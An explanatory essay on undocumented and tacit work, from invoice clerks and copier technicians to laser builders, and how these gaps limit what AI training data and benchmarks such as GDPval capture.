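# Undocumented work and what AI training and evaluation miss because of it

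## What leaves a record at work, and how records become training data and tests

Undocumented work leaves no record of how someone did it, because they spoke, used their hands, settled things informally or relied on a judgement they never stated. Most jobs include some. Developers train AI models mostly on records (web pages, books, code, people's ratings of answers) and test them mostly on tasks that someone has written down. Work that people don't write down therefore reaches the models indirectly, if at all, and may never come up in the tests.

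Suppose a firm orders 100 air filters and the supplier's invoice arrives for 120. Accounts departments catch such errors by matching documents. *Blockchain Based Accounts Payable Platform for Goods Trade* (2021) defines a two-way match as a check that the quantity and price on the invoice do not exceed those on the purchase order; a three-way match also checks that the invoice does not cover more goods than arrived. This invoice fails, so the firm's software marks it "flagged". A clerk phones the supplier and learns that the buyer had asked for an extra carton of 20 by phone. The clerk then asks a warehouse colleague, who checks the shelves and finds the carton, which nobody had recorded as received. The clerk pays the invoice. The software's event log, a table of time-stamped steps, contains only two entries for all of this, "flagged" and "released".

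The filters example is made up, but *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (Suchman, 1983) describes a similar real case, recorded on tape. In 1979, a clerk and a supervisor in the accounting office of a large corporation were dealing with an overdue invoice whose purchase order had vanished. The paperwork showed eight items received and two of them paid for, and the supplier said that one last payment, for two more, would finish the order. That left four items with no bill and no payment. The clerk then noticed that one of the paid invoices was a page two, and that the $117 of tax on it did not fit the goods it listed. The four items therefore had to be on page one, which the office no longer had. The supervisor told the clerk to phone the supplier and offer to pay the overdue bill in exchange for a copy of the missing page. In such cases, Suchman writes, the office pays as though the record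 were complete and fills in the paper afterwards. Suchman sees an orderly file as the staff's goal and the work as whatever they do to reach it, and does not regard this as faking.

### Four ways for work to go missing

Nobody recorded the clerk's two conversations or the walk to the shelves. Speech and physical action leave no record unless someone sets out to capture them, and instruments don't necessarily help. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, recalls visiting a chemical company whose new central control room, with data from all over the plant, gave it less control than it had expected. Experienced operators had been catching trouble early by walking around and noticing a new smell or a change in the sound, but they no longer did this once they were in the control room. This is only one anecdote, but the plant's many sensors still missed the signs its operators had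 relied on.

The clerk might struggle to say why they believed the supplier. Perhaps the supplier had always been honest before, the sum was small, or the voice on the phone sounded bored rather than evasive. Knowledge that people use but have not put into words, and perhaps cannot, is usually called tacit knowledge. Shaw, a software engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes it from *implicit* context. Context here means the information about a particular job, client or workplace that a person needs to do a task properly, and it is implicit if someone could in principle work it out from other information. For example, a patient reader of old e-mails might find out that this buyer likes to add to orders by phone. The clerk's ability to recognize a bad excuse would probably be harder to work out from records.

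"Released" records how the matter ended, but not that the clerk first suspected a typing error, or how the clerk came to drop that guess. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people leave knowledge unrecorded when writing it down takes more effort than it seems worth. Researchers publish the experiments that worked, programmers document an interface but not the debugging, and doctors note the diagnosis but not the ones they rejected. They also repeat an estimate that organisations document only 5 to 20 per cent of what they know, though it is hard to see how anyone would measure the rest. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) treats recovering a professional's method from observed behaviour as an ill-posed problem, because any finite set of observations fits many different methods. For example, a clerk who releases every flagged invoice after an hour, without calling anyone, leaves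 the same two lines in the log.

The invoice, the purchase order and the log exist, but only inside the firm's accounting system. They are closed records, which model developers cannot use because they are private, confidential or held in a firm's own software. Access could fix this gap, unlike those described above. The firm could license its files or let a model read them on the job, but nobody can recover a phone call that wasn't recorded. So "the model is bad at accounts because accounts work is undocumented" can mean either that the records are closed or that they were never made, and these problems need different remedies. Access also has conditions attached. *The Digital Apprentice* raises consent, confidentiality and data protection as matters to settle before anyone starts recording professional conversations. Even a developer with access to this firm's system would find the entries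 "flagged" and "released" but no record of the phone call.

### From work to dataset

Several steps connect the clerk's morning of work to a score on a leaderboard. Work done on or through a computer leaves data behind, called a digital trace. Developers gather some of these traces into a dataset and train a model on it. Somebody writes test tasks, and a grader scores the model's answers. People who write these tasks usually start from finished work or their own experience, not from the training data, but both the training data and the tests go back to what somebody recorded.

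Software development should leave good records, because so much of the work happens on a computer. Aranda and Venolia (2016) checked this at Microsoft in *The Secret Life of Bugs*, which dates back to a 2008 internship. They reconstructed the history of each of ten recently closed bugs four times: from the bug database alone, then with e-mails and other repositories added, then with a person interpreting those records, and finally with interviews of the people involved. The database entry was wrong or misleading in seven cases and incomplete in all ten. For the most complicated bug, the four histories contained 17, 78, 149 and 220 events.

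That last case is not typical, though. In eight of the ten, interviews added two events or fewer to what a careful reader had already found. They mostly added reasons, such as why a group decided against a fix or why nothing was recorded for weeks. Aranda and Venolia suspect that this is less of a problem in open-source projects, because their contributors communicate mostly in writing. If so, models may get a fairer picture of programming from public code projects than from companies' internal records.

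Some records of work never reach the training data. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, which gives a rough idea of what is included. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists web crawls, public datasets, licensed and other private datasets, chats and coding sessions from users who allow it, text generated by other models, and acquired physical texts. Anthropic's crawler does not bypass paywalls or password protection, which many closed records sit behind. The entry for audio and video is "Not applicable", although some of the synthetic data came from speech-to-text models, so some speech presumably arrived as transcripts. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra lists public datasets of text, images, video and audio. Developers can therefore use audio, but clerks' phone calls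 are rarely published. Filtering removes more material. OpenAI reports that it filtered the data for its earlier GPT-5.6 to reduce personal information, which business correspondence is full of.

Nobody outside the companies can say much more than this about what the training data contains. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin graded the public summaries of training data it could find, and its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. AIAL's later *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to lack one, and gives both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra a D+ for usefulness. Claims that some kind of work "isn't in the training data" are therefore inferences, sometimes strong ones, from which records are public and which are locked.

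### How a model learns from records

Language models are trained mostly by predicting text. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Anthropic says it trained Claude Opus 5 on more than ten trillion tokens of text. From the firm's log alone, a model trained this way could learn that "released" tends to follow "flagged", which is true but not very useful. Developers can also fine-tune a model by continuing its training on a narrower body of data, such as medical or legal text.

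Developers also train models on human preferences. People compare answers to the same request and pick the better one. In the standard version, a second model learns to predict those picks, and developers adjust the first model until the second scores its answers highly. Raters don't have to explain their picks, so the training data can include judgement that nobody has put into words.

In the third method, the model attempts a task many times. A program checks each attempt, for example by running software tests, or another model marks it against a rubric (a written list of criteria). Training then makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. This method requires a task and a way of marking it, but no record of how people do the task, and the model learns only as much about quality as the marking captures.

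In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much marking leaves out. They used 2.8 million texts that people had already judged in the ordinary course of things, such as code changes that maintainers merged or refused, papers that reviewers accepted and stories that readers voted for. They predicted the judgements with checking programs alone, then with programs and rubrics together, then with a model trained directly on the texts and verdicts, which could pick up things that no rubric mentioned. Programs and rubrics accounted for at least 85 per cent of the shared preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and for 61 to 85 per cent in humour, fiction and peer review. The remaining gap tended to be wider when more people took part in a judgement. Spangher and colleagues do not claim to have shown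 that tacit knowledge fills it.

The direct model did better because it had examples, so a model can learn a judgment that is hard to put into words as long as the verdicts are recorded. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) goes further and reports that language models can uncover experts' tacit knowledge from their decisions and put it into words for novices. This requires a record of what the expert decided and, presumably, of what the expert was looking at. In the clerk's case, only the decision was recorded.

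### From written task to score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare models, and its builders need work that can be written down. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built OpenAI's GDPval benchmark by starting with the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Within each sector they chose the occupations with the largest total wages, provided that at least 60 per cent of the occupation's tasks were digital. They took the task lists from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request, usually some reference files, and a finished product to compare against. *GDPval* acknowledges that this excludes manual work and tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication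 between people. The prompts also supply the full context, which the paper acknowledges often takes effort to find in real life. These limits would exclude most of the clerk's morning in the air-filter case.

*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a test that comes as close to the clerk's job as a written test is likely to. An AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, gets six fictional invoices with their purchase orders and goods receipts. It has to list every discrepancy, post only the invoices that match in full, and submit a report. A scoring program checks that the agent posted exactly the right invoices and found exactly the right discrepancies. This is a sensible task, and real clerks do this part too. But the agent is supposed to report a mismatched invoice and leave it unposted, whereas the clerk picked up the phone at that point. In one version, a goods receipt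 is corrected partway through the test, and the agent gets a written notice of the correction when it first opens the receipt. The clerk had to ask somebody in the warehouse. Zhu and colleagues state that they do not measure speech, physical action or real social interaction.

Scoring also loses some information, though less than one might expect. GDPval's graders were professionals who compared unlabelled work from people and models and picked the better piece, so their unstated sense of good work did count. They agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time. The best model they compared, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human's work in just under half the comparisons, and newer models have since done better. But the graders could not see how the work was done, so they could not tell a spreadsheet based on a call to the supplier from one based on a correct guess.

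Undocumented work can make models weaker and their test scores misleading. A model whose training data shows only that an invoice was "flagged" and then "released" has no example of the calls made in between, and may handle invoices less well as a result. A high score on an invoice-matching benchmark may also mislead a manager into thinking the model can run accounts payable, even if the model is good at matching invoices. Sometimes the missing records do no harm. For example, a model that can email the supplier, wait for the reply and ask for a stock count might settle the invoice perfectly well without ever having seen a record of a clerk doing so. Which of these happens very likely differs from one kind of work to another, and depends a good deal on why nobody wrote the work down.

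## Theories of why some knowledge is not written down

The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. Polanyi's book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) begins with the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". The usual example is a face. Most people can pick a friend out of a crowd of thousands but can't say how, and any description they gave would also fit a great many strangers. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) describes a British police file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the likeness was only ever one clue among others. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice named Gold, and recognized Gold only in a film that showed him walking about.

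People can have a skill without knowing the rule behind it. Polanyi's *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966) gives the rule that keeps a bicycle upright. When the bicycle tips by an angle α at speed v, the rider must steer towards the side it is tipping to, along a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it doesn't help a beginner to stay on.

Polanyi's explanation for unwritten knowledge is that people can describe what they attend to, but often can't describe what they rely on while doing so. A cyclist relies on many small movements while attending to the ride as a whole. Someone who feels their way with a stick notices the kerb it touches rather than the jerks against their palm. A pianist who concentrates on their fingers can freeze.

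Polanyi grants that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, and says only that people had the skill before anyone had studied it. But he also makes a stronger claim, that all explicit knowledge rests on tacit knowledge. A learner who has memorised a driving manual must still work out at the wheel what its words refer to. A teacher can point to examples and correct mistakes, but the pupil has to take the last step alone. If Polanyi is right, no documentation is complete, though it may well be good enough.

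A 1967 review of *The Tacit Dimension* objected that Polanyi had assumed that tacit "knowing" was knowledge, when it might be only patterned behaviour. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins answers that people who can ride a bicycle know how to ride one, whether or not they know how they do it. Whether this ability counts as knowledge matters little for AI, since the practical question is whether a model can do the job.

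### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins thinks Polanyi made tacit knowledge more mysterious than it needed to be. His *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) sorts it into three kinds, according to what stops people from putting it into words.

*Relational* tacit knowledge could be put into words, but people keep it secret, as workers sometimes do, or don't realize what others need to hear. The clerk in the air-filter example would happily tell anyone about the extra carton, but nobody asked. A machine could acquire this knowledge by asking for it, or by reading it once somebody has written it down, so the obstacle is access to people who are willing to answer.

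Until somebody asks, though, relational knowledge looks just like the other kinds, because a newcomer can get it only by spending time with the people who have it. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, reports that Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of sapphire's quality factor (a measure of how slowly vibrations in the crystal die away), and blames at least part of the delay on missing tacit knowledge. Collins later admitted to mixing up the three kinds in everything written before the 2010 book, including a well-known study of laser builders, much of whose knowledge turned out to be relational. We therefore can't tell from the 20-year delay how much the Western scientists could have learned from a frank conversation. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, argues that relational knowledge deserves more attention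 than Collins gives it, because it shows how unclear the line between tacit and explicit knowledge is. It may be the most important kind for AI, because offices seem to contain so much of it.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge is physical skill that people have but can't describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins attributes this to the limits of human bodies and brains, which are too slow to apply Polanyi's formula for balancing while falling over. On the Moon, where things fall more slowly, a rider might have time to work out each correction. A machine doesn't need the human's knowledge to balance. With good sensors and a fast processor, it can apply the formula on Earth, or it could learn by trial and error, with falling over as the sign of failure.

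*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, and individuals draw on it. Collins's examples include the rules of a language. Cycling also has a collective part, because riding in traffic depends on local habits about who gives way to whom. Collins also discusses a master baker. A machine could take over much of the baker's work, but not judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. A martial artist could win by hitting the opponent with a baseball bat, but that would be a wrong move, and only the community of martial artists makes it so. As Taber (2013) summarizes this view in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, brains in a society connect somewhat as neurons do in a single brain, and individuals live on the shared knowledge as parasites.

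Collins thinks this kind of knowledge is the hardest for machines because people acquire it by living among others who have it. No single expert holds all of it, so interviewing experts or measuring their movements won't extract it. Collins argues that small improvements on known methods won't give machines this knowledge, but allows that some genius might explain how social life works tomorrow.

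Language now looks like a bad example for this argument, because language models write fluently in many languages after training mostly on text, without growing up in a society. In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), Collins still held that a machine would have to be part of human society to master language fully. Perhaps some subtler kind of mastery does require that, but the models have plainly learned a great deal of what Collins counted as collective knowledge. It may be more useful to ask how much the group writes. English speakers have written an enormous amount, though few of them could state the rules they follow. But the staff of one accounts office may all know how large a discrepancy they can let pass and never have mentioned it in an email.

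### Writing things down as a cost

Economists tend to ask whether it was worth anyone's while to write the knowledge down. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) think that economists had been using the word "tacit" too loosely, and that a good deal of knowledge stays uncodified because codifying it costs more than it returns. They also point out that a group may have absorbed a manual so thoroughly that its members no longer consult or mention it. An outsider may then conclude that the knowledge is tacit, although somebody wrote it down long ago.

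In the air-filter case, suppose the clerk needs ten minutes to write up the phone call, and the note would save a colleague fifteen minutes if the same buyer ordered by phone again. If the chance of this is one in ten, the note saves a minute and a half on average, less than the time it takes to write, so it is sensible not to write it. If forty clerks met the same problem every week, somebody would already have put it in the manual.

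On this view, people write down what recurs, stays the same for a while and serves many readers, and they skip what is rare, local or about to change. The clerk also doesn't consider the benefit to a company that might one day train a model on the note. That could change if developers began paying for such notes, or if software transcribed the call and wrote the note for free. Liu and colleagues cite Polanyi for their view that knowledge stays implicit when extracting it costs too much. But Polanyi's cyclist is silent because he can't explain how he keeps his balance, not because he wants to save effort. The cost argument comes from economists, and it fits the clerk's phone call much better than it fits the clerk's ability to recognize a bad excuse.

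Paul Duguid, a critic of the economists' account, objected that a codebook is useless to someone who doesn't already know how to read and apply it. The article *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* discusses this objection alongside Polanyi's original idea. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, accepts Duguid's point and adds a reason why this knowledge is hard to sell. Outsiders can see how productive an expert is but not the knowledge behind it, so nobody can verify that the expert has handed it all over, which makes a contract to do so hard to enforce.

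In Ide's model, novices therefore work beside an expert for low wages in exchange for knowledge, and come out with the expert's level of skill. As a result, automating junior tasks can raise output at first but slow growth later, if it moves novices away from the best experts. An AI developer who hires experts to write down what they know would presumably face the same difficulty in checking what it receives, since it can count the pages but has no simple way to tell what the experts left out.

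### Can tacit knowledge become explicit?

The management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka thought that companies constantly convert tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge, and that the good ones do it deliberately. Nonaka's 1994 theory has four processes. People pick up tacit knowledge from one another by working together (socialization), put it into words, metaphors or models (externalization), merge the resulting documents with others (combination), and practise what the documents describe until it becomes second nature (internalization).

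Nonaka's best-known example is a bread machine that the Japanese firm Matsushita developed in the 1980s. Its engineers could not get the machine to knead dough properly. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer on the team, trained with a hotel's head baker and noticed that he twisted and stretched the dough. After about a year of trial and error, the team fitted ribs inside the machine that reproduced the stretching, and the machine made good bread.

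Haridimos Tsoukas, an organisation theorist, rejected this reading in the 2003 essay *Do We Really Understand Tacit Knowledge?*, arguing that Nonaka treats tacit knowledge as explicit knowledge that nobody has yet put into words. For Polanyi, the tacit and the explicit are parts of a single act, in which a person relies on some things to attend to others, so nobody can take the tacit part out and convert it. Polanyi's text supports Tsoukas, since it describes the two as "not sharply divided". Tanaka found a useful new description of one thing the baker did, but the baker went on relying on the feel of the dough and on much else that never reached the design team.

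Both sides can agree that the machine kneads bread, so their disagreement is partly about words. But if Nonaka is right, a good enough written description of what an expert does should teach the skill to somebody who lacks it, whereas Tsoukas would expect it to help mostly people who already have some practice. Collins's baker example is a useful compromise between them, because the machine took over the kneading while people still judged the loaf.

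Liu and colleagues apply Nonaka's terms to AI. They propose "knowledge objects", written statements of the reasoning patterns a model uses, with the evidence for each and its limits, so that people can check and endorse them. This would be externalization with a model in place of the baker. Tsoukas's objection seems to apply here too, because a statement about how to review code can be true and useful without describing what the model does when it reviews code.

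### Polanyi's paradox

In 2014 the economist David Autor used Polanyi's idea to explain why computers had taken over some jobs and not others. A programmer has to spell out every step. This is possible for payroll because people can state the rules. But when people recognize a chair or write a persuasive paragraph, they follow rules they can't state. Autor named this obstacle "Polanyi's paradox". The paradox would explain why computers were far better than people at arithmetic but still bad at things any child can do.

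Machine learning offers a way around this problem, as Autor discussed, because the programmer no longer has to write the rule. Instead, they collect examples, each pairing an input x (say, a photograph) with the right output y (the person's name), and choose a flexible formula f with adjustable parameters. A computer then searches for the parameter values that minimize the average error between f(x) and y. If the search goes well, the formula also gives the right output for new photographs. Polanyi's medical students learn to read chest X-rays in much the same way, from many cases and a teacher who corrects them.

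A machine can learn to do something even if the people who do it can't explain how, provided that the data is good enough. An experiment that Polanyi liked to cite shows why. The psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when those syllables appeared, but could not correctly say which syllables they were. Their knowledge was tacit, but anyone with the experimenters' notes could reproduce it by listing the syllables that came before a shock.

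A model can learn to match an expert's decisions only if its data contains what the expert relied on. Suppose that among invoices that look identical in the log, the supplier is right 70 times in 100. A clerk who phones and has someone check the shelves will decide nearly all of them correctly. A model that sees only the log can do no better than pay every invoice and be wrong 30 times in 100. Another million invoices would make its estimate of the 70 per cent more precise but would not help it tell which invoices are correct. The clerk acted on an unrecorded variable, a fact that influenced the decision but does not appear in the data. A model might still get that fact from old e-mails about the buyer's habits or by making its own phone call.

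Machine learning also needs a measure of success. It suits face recognition because somebody can check whose face it was. An office seldom checks whether it was right to pay an invoice, so a developer might treat the clerk's decisions as the correct answers, and the model would then learn the clerk's mistakes too. Outcomes may also be missing for a whole class of cases, such as refused loans, where nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. Where quality is a matter of taste, as with Collins's loaf, recorded judgments can serve as the measure, as they did for Spangher and colleagues.

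Machine learning also needs enough examples. If a certain kind of fraud affects one invoice in a thousand, a set of 500 invoices has about a 61 per cent chance of containing no example of it. Autor reported that some researchers expected machine learning to get things right only on average, and to miss many of the most informative exceptions. Models already trained on trillions of words can often learn from a few new examples. That training helps most when the new work resembles something people have written about, and less with one office's private habits, which may also change before anyone has collected enough examples.

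When this works, the learned rule is stored in the model's parameters, where nobody can simply read it. Liu and colleagues point out that the explanations models give often do not match how they reached their answers. A firm might replace a clerk who could not explain a good judgement with a model that cannot reliably explain it either.

### What the theories predict

These accounts lead to different predictions, which researchers can test. If Polanyi is right, willing experts with plenty of time will still leave out things they demonstrably use, and novices with only the written instructions will fail until they have practised. The economists would expect the gaps to shrink as recording gets cheaper or becomes profitable, and fastest for work that many people repeat. If experts keep leaving out the same things even when they are paid well to be thorough, cost can't be the whole explanation.

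Collins's scheme implies that a model's failures at work should be of different kinds. Some should disappear once somebody tells the model the missing fact, because the knowledge was only relational. The failures that remain in office work should mostly involve what a particular group accepts, and should be worst where the group is small and its members mostly talk rather than write. Models should be able to learn physical skills with better sensors and more practice, without craftspeople first having to explain what they do.

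If the machine-learning reply is right, how well models do a task should depend much less on how well people can explain it than on what its records contain. Models should do well at reading X-rays, because the records include the images and later diagnoses, even though experts struggle to explain how they do it. They should do badly at deciding from the log alone whether to release a flagged invoice, even though a clerk could easily explain that you phone the supplier and ask.

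## Studies that watch people work or ask experts to describe it

Researchers can check these theories by watching people work and comparing what they do with what the manuals and files contain, or by asking experts to explain a task and looking for what they left out. They have done both for more than fifty years, usually with small groups. The best-known figure from this work, that experts omit about 70 per cent of what they do, is based on about twenty surgeons.

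### The copier with the wrong error codes

The anthropologist Julian Orr joined Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto in 1979 to provide technical support for two machines under development there. By 1984, according to Books in Progress, he was studying the technicians who repaired customers' copiers. The study became a book, *Talking about Machines* (Orr, 2016), first published in 1996.

John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid retold one of Orr's cases in a 1991 article, and SmarterArticles' *AI-Rich, Experience-Poor* (2026) also describes it. A technician was trying to fix a copier that produced many error codes and crashed when tested, but the codes didn't match the crashes. Xerox's documentation linked each error to a code and each code to a repair, so with the codes wrong, the only option it left was to replace the machine. The technician called in a specialist, who was baffled too. They spent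 five hours telling each other about other copiers with similar symptoms and checking each story against the machine, and reached a diagnosis after about a dozen stories.

Orr calls such anecdotes "war stories" and thinks technicians solved their hardest problems by swapping these stories. The official definition of the job left this out, along with much else that the work depended on. For example, Geiger (2008), in *Talking About Machines by Julian Orr*, highlights Orr's claim that technicians maintain a three-way relationship between themselves, their customers and the machines, but a repair manual covers only the machines.

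The technicians' stories were already in words, so this knowledge was not tacit in Polanyi's sense. Nobody had written the stories down, but anybody with a tape recorder could have collected them. Perhaps the technicians couldn't have explained how one story reminded them of another, or why a particular one seemed to fit. But much of what Xerox's manuals lacked was ordinary talk that the company could have recorded. The case also shows that data can look complete when it isn't. The copier recorded its faults, but a model trained on Xerox's fault codes and repairs would have learned the official links between them, which were no use on this machine.

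### A laser that nobody could build from the papers

Orr's technicians had each other to talk to. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) examines what happened to physicists who tried to learn a technique by reading. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, had a new kind of gas laser, later known as the TEA laser, working in 1968. It kept the laser secret for two years and announced it early in 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, interviewed their staff and looked at their equipment. Collins later interviewed people at five North American laboratories from which the technique had spread. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days.

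Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or phoned people who had a working laser, or had taken on somebody from a laboratory that had one. Often one visit wasn't enough, and they visited or phoned again after a failed attempt.

Some of the gaps in the papers were deliberate. A scientist at Origin said that a published article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Others told visitors the truth but volunteered nothing, which kept information secret because visitors didn't know what to ask. Others didn't know that a detail mattered. Physics Today's *Q&A* with Collins gives the example of a large, heavy capacitor. A circuit diagram doesn't show how far apart to put the parts, and a physicist working from one would naturally put the capacitor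 on the bench. The wire from there to the laser's top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance (its resistance to changes in current) would be too high for the laser to work. Someone who had visited another laboratory would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

Even the experts were sometimes wrong about what mattered. One group passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which a British laboratory found impossible. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked, so most of the precision was unnecessary, but the instructions had left that out. Collins reckons that talking to the other British group could have saved the first laboratory perhaps six months and £2,000.

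A later, more detailed article gave scale drawings, instructions for making a special tool, and lists of part numbers, but an American university group trying to follow it still began by phoning its authors to ask whether the tolerances were right. After the call, the group decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium.

This fits the prediction that novices with only written instructions will fail, but it doesn't show that instructions must always fail. Collins grants that somebody might reinvent the laser without reading anything, and notes that two laboratories were no more than six months behind Origin with the more advanced version. The device was also very new. One of its developers admitted having four theories of how it worked, all contradicting each other, and some large lasers ran perhaps one day in five. Collins later recognized that much of what the papers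 lacked was relational knowledge. A model trained on the journal articles of 1971 would have had about as much information as the British physicists had before they phoned anyone.

The study has an advantage over most fieldwork because Collins could tell whether someone had learned the technique by whether their laser worked. It is much harder to tell whether an office has learned to handle awkward suppliers.

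### Plans, ships and invisible work

Suchman, who had recorded the search for the missing invoice page, later filmed people using a photocopier at Xerox for *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). They were first-time users and worked in pairs so that they would talk. The copier had a computerized help system. Its designers had given it a plan for each kind of copying job, and it tracked the users' progress from the actions it could detect, such as button presses. Suchman's transcripts put those actions in one column and everything else in another. Most of the users' reasoning was in the second column, where they read the instructions aloud, disagreed about them and wondered what had gone wrong. When a confused pair happened to press the expected button, the machine continued as if nothing were wrong.

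Suchman concluded that people draw on plans but don't follow them step by step. A canoeist may study the rapids and plan a route, but once in the water will react to the current. The canoeist is probably still better off with a plan. But a procedure manual, however accurate, gives a poor idea of what people do when the procedure doesn't fit.

Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist, studied navigators aboard a US Navy helicopter carrier for *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). Near land, sailors on either side of the bridge took the bearings of landmarks and read them over a telephone line to a recorder, who wrote them in a log for a colleague to plot on the chart. No one person worked out the ship's position alone. During one approach to harbour the gyrocompass failed, so the team had to correct every bearing by hand. After many muddled attempts they settled into an efficient way of dividing the arithmetic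 that nobody had designed. The log was kept for bearings, so it would not have shown how they did this. Interviewing the best navigator would not have helped much either, since the method depended on several people and the order in which they spoke.

In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) draw on Suchman and Hutchins to argue that an activity becomes a different job when the materials, tools or roles change. For example, a reviewer who writes up a grant application from a prepared dossier is doing different work from one who has to find the documents in an archive, because somebody has already chosen the first reviewer's evidence.

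Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss's essay *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (1999) draws on earlier studies of domestic servants, whose employers behaved as if they were not in the room, and of nurses, whose work hospital records had largely left out. A group of nursing researchers in Iowa had tried to correct this by drawing up a standard list of what nurses do. Star and Strauss saw the benefit, since work that nobody sees is easy to underpay, but they warned that recording work can also bring surveillance and more paperwork. Workers may therefore have good reasons to leave things off the record, beyond the time it takes to write them down. Collins's physicists also had a reason, since they feared that a bigger laboratory would take their ideas and succeed first.

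This fieldwork can't show how common such gaps are, or whether undocumented work takes up 5 per cent of a job or 50. Orr's copier became famous because it was a strange case, and on most visits the error codes may have been fine. Most of the settings are also old, and an observer looking for improvisation will probably notice more of it than one looking for routine. One good case may still be enough to show that a kind of undocumented work exists and how it helps. But it doesn't show that a machine would need the same knowledge, since the technicians might not have needed their stories that day if Xerox had fixed the error codes.

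### How much of the day people spend talking

Time-use studies measure how people spend their working hours. Henry Mintzberg, a management scholar, followed five chief executives for a week each in the late 1960s and timed what they did. *The Nature of Managerial Work* (1973) reports that they spent 78 per cent of their time in spoken communication, mostly in scheduled meetings, and 22 per cent on desk work. For *How CEOs Manage Time* (Porter and Nohria, 2018), the assistants of 27 chief executives, most of them at large public companies, logged their bosses' time in 15-minute blocks for 13 weeks. The executives spent 61 per cent of their working time face to face with other people, 24 per cent on electronic communication, and the rest on the phone and on letters and other paper.

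For *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (2016), Sinsky and colleagues had observers follow 57 American doctors in four specialties for a total of 430 hours. The doctors spent 27 per cent of their office day face to face with patients and 49 per cent on electronic health records and other desk work.

Chief executives are not typical managers, and these samples are small, but the studies of doctors and executives suggest that the share of work done by talking varies greatly between professional jobs. That share is only a rough guide to how much work goes unrecorded. A doctor writes down part of what a patient says, and somebody may take minutes at a board meeting. An hour of typing, meanwhile, may produce a long document that leaves out its author's reasons. Most of the doctors' records are also closed to developers.

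### How to interview an expert

Collins doubted that asking people to describe their work would reveal much of their tacit knowledge. A person might remember that Mr Jones taught them to solve equations in a particular week, but not who taught them to use symbols such as *x*, because they picked that up gradually.

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for getting around this. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Cognitive Task Analysis* describes it as a way to capture how people make decisions, reason and process information. It usually involves a structured interview. Asking "how do you do this?" gets a short summary, so the analyst asks about specifics. For *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) asked surgeons about the goal of a procedure, the equipment, the main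 steps, when to do it and when not to, and every decision along the way, including the conditions for choosing each alternative. They turned each transcript into a written procedure for the surgeon to correct, merged the procedures into one, and sent it to all the surgeons for further corrections.

An interviewer using this method would ask the clerk with the air filters questions such as "what would the supplier have had to say for you to refuse payment?" instead of "how do you handle flagged invoices?" The clerk may never have thought about this, but can probably answer it. The clerk would have more trouble with "how does a bored voice differ from an evasive one?"

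Cognitive task analysis is slow. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, who used it to study how surgeons teach, cite an estimate that an experienced analyst needs 30 to 35 hours for each hour of expertise. This is partly why samples are usually tiny. But Militello, Salwei and colleagues, in *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, adapted it for 102 anaesthesiologists, who each worked through simulated emergencies. Militello (2026) looks back on more than thirty years of such research, most of it about people who make hard decisions in real settings.

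### Where the 70 per cent comes from

In the description of a training course, *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills for research*, Yates, Feldon and Clark write, "Experts omit about 70% of the decisions they make." Later writers have stretched this to 70% of the steps, or of all the information a novice needs. The figure comes mainly from three small studies of surgeons.

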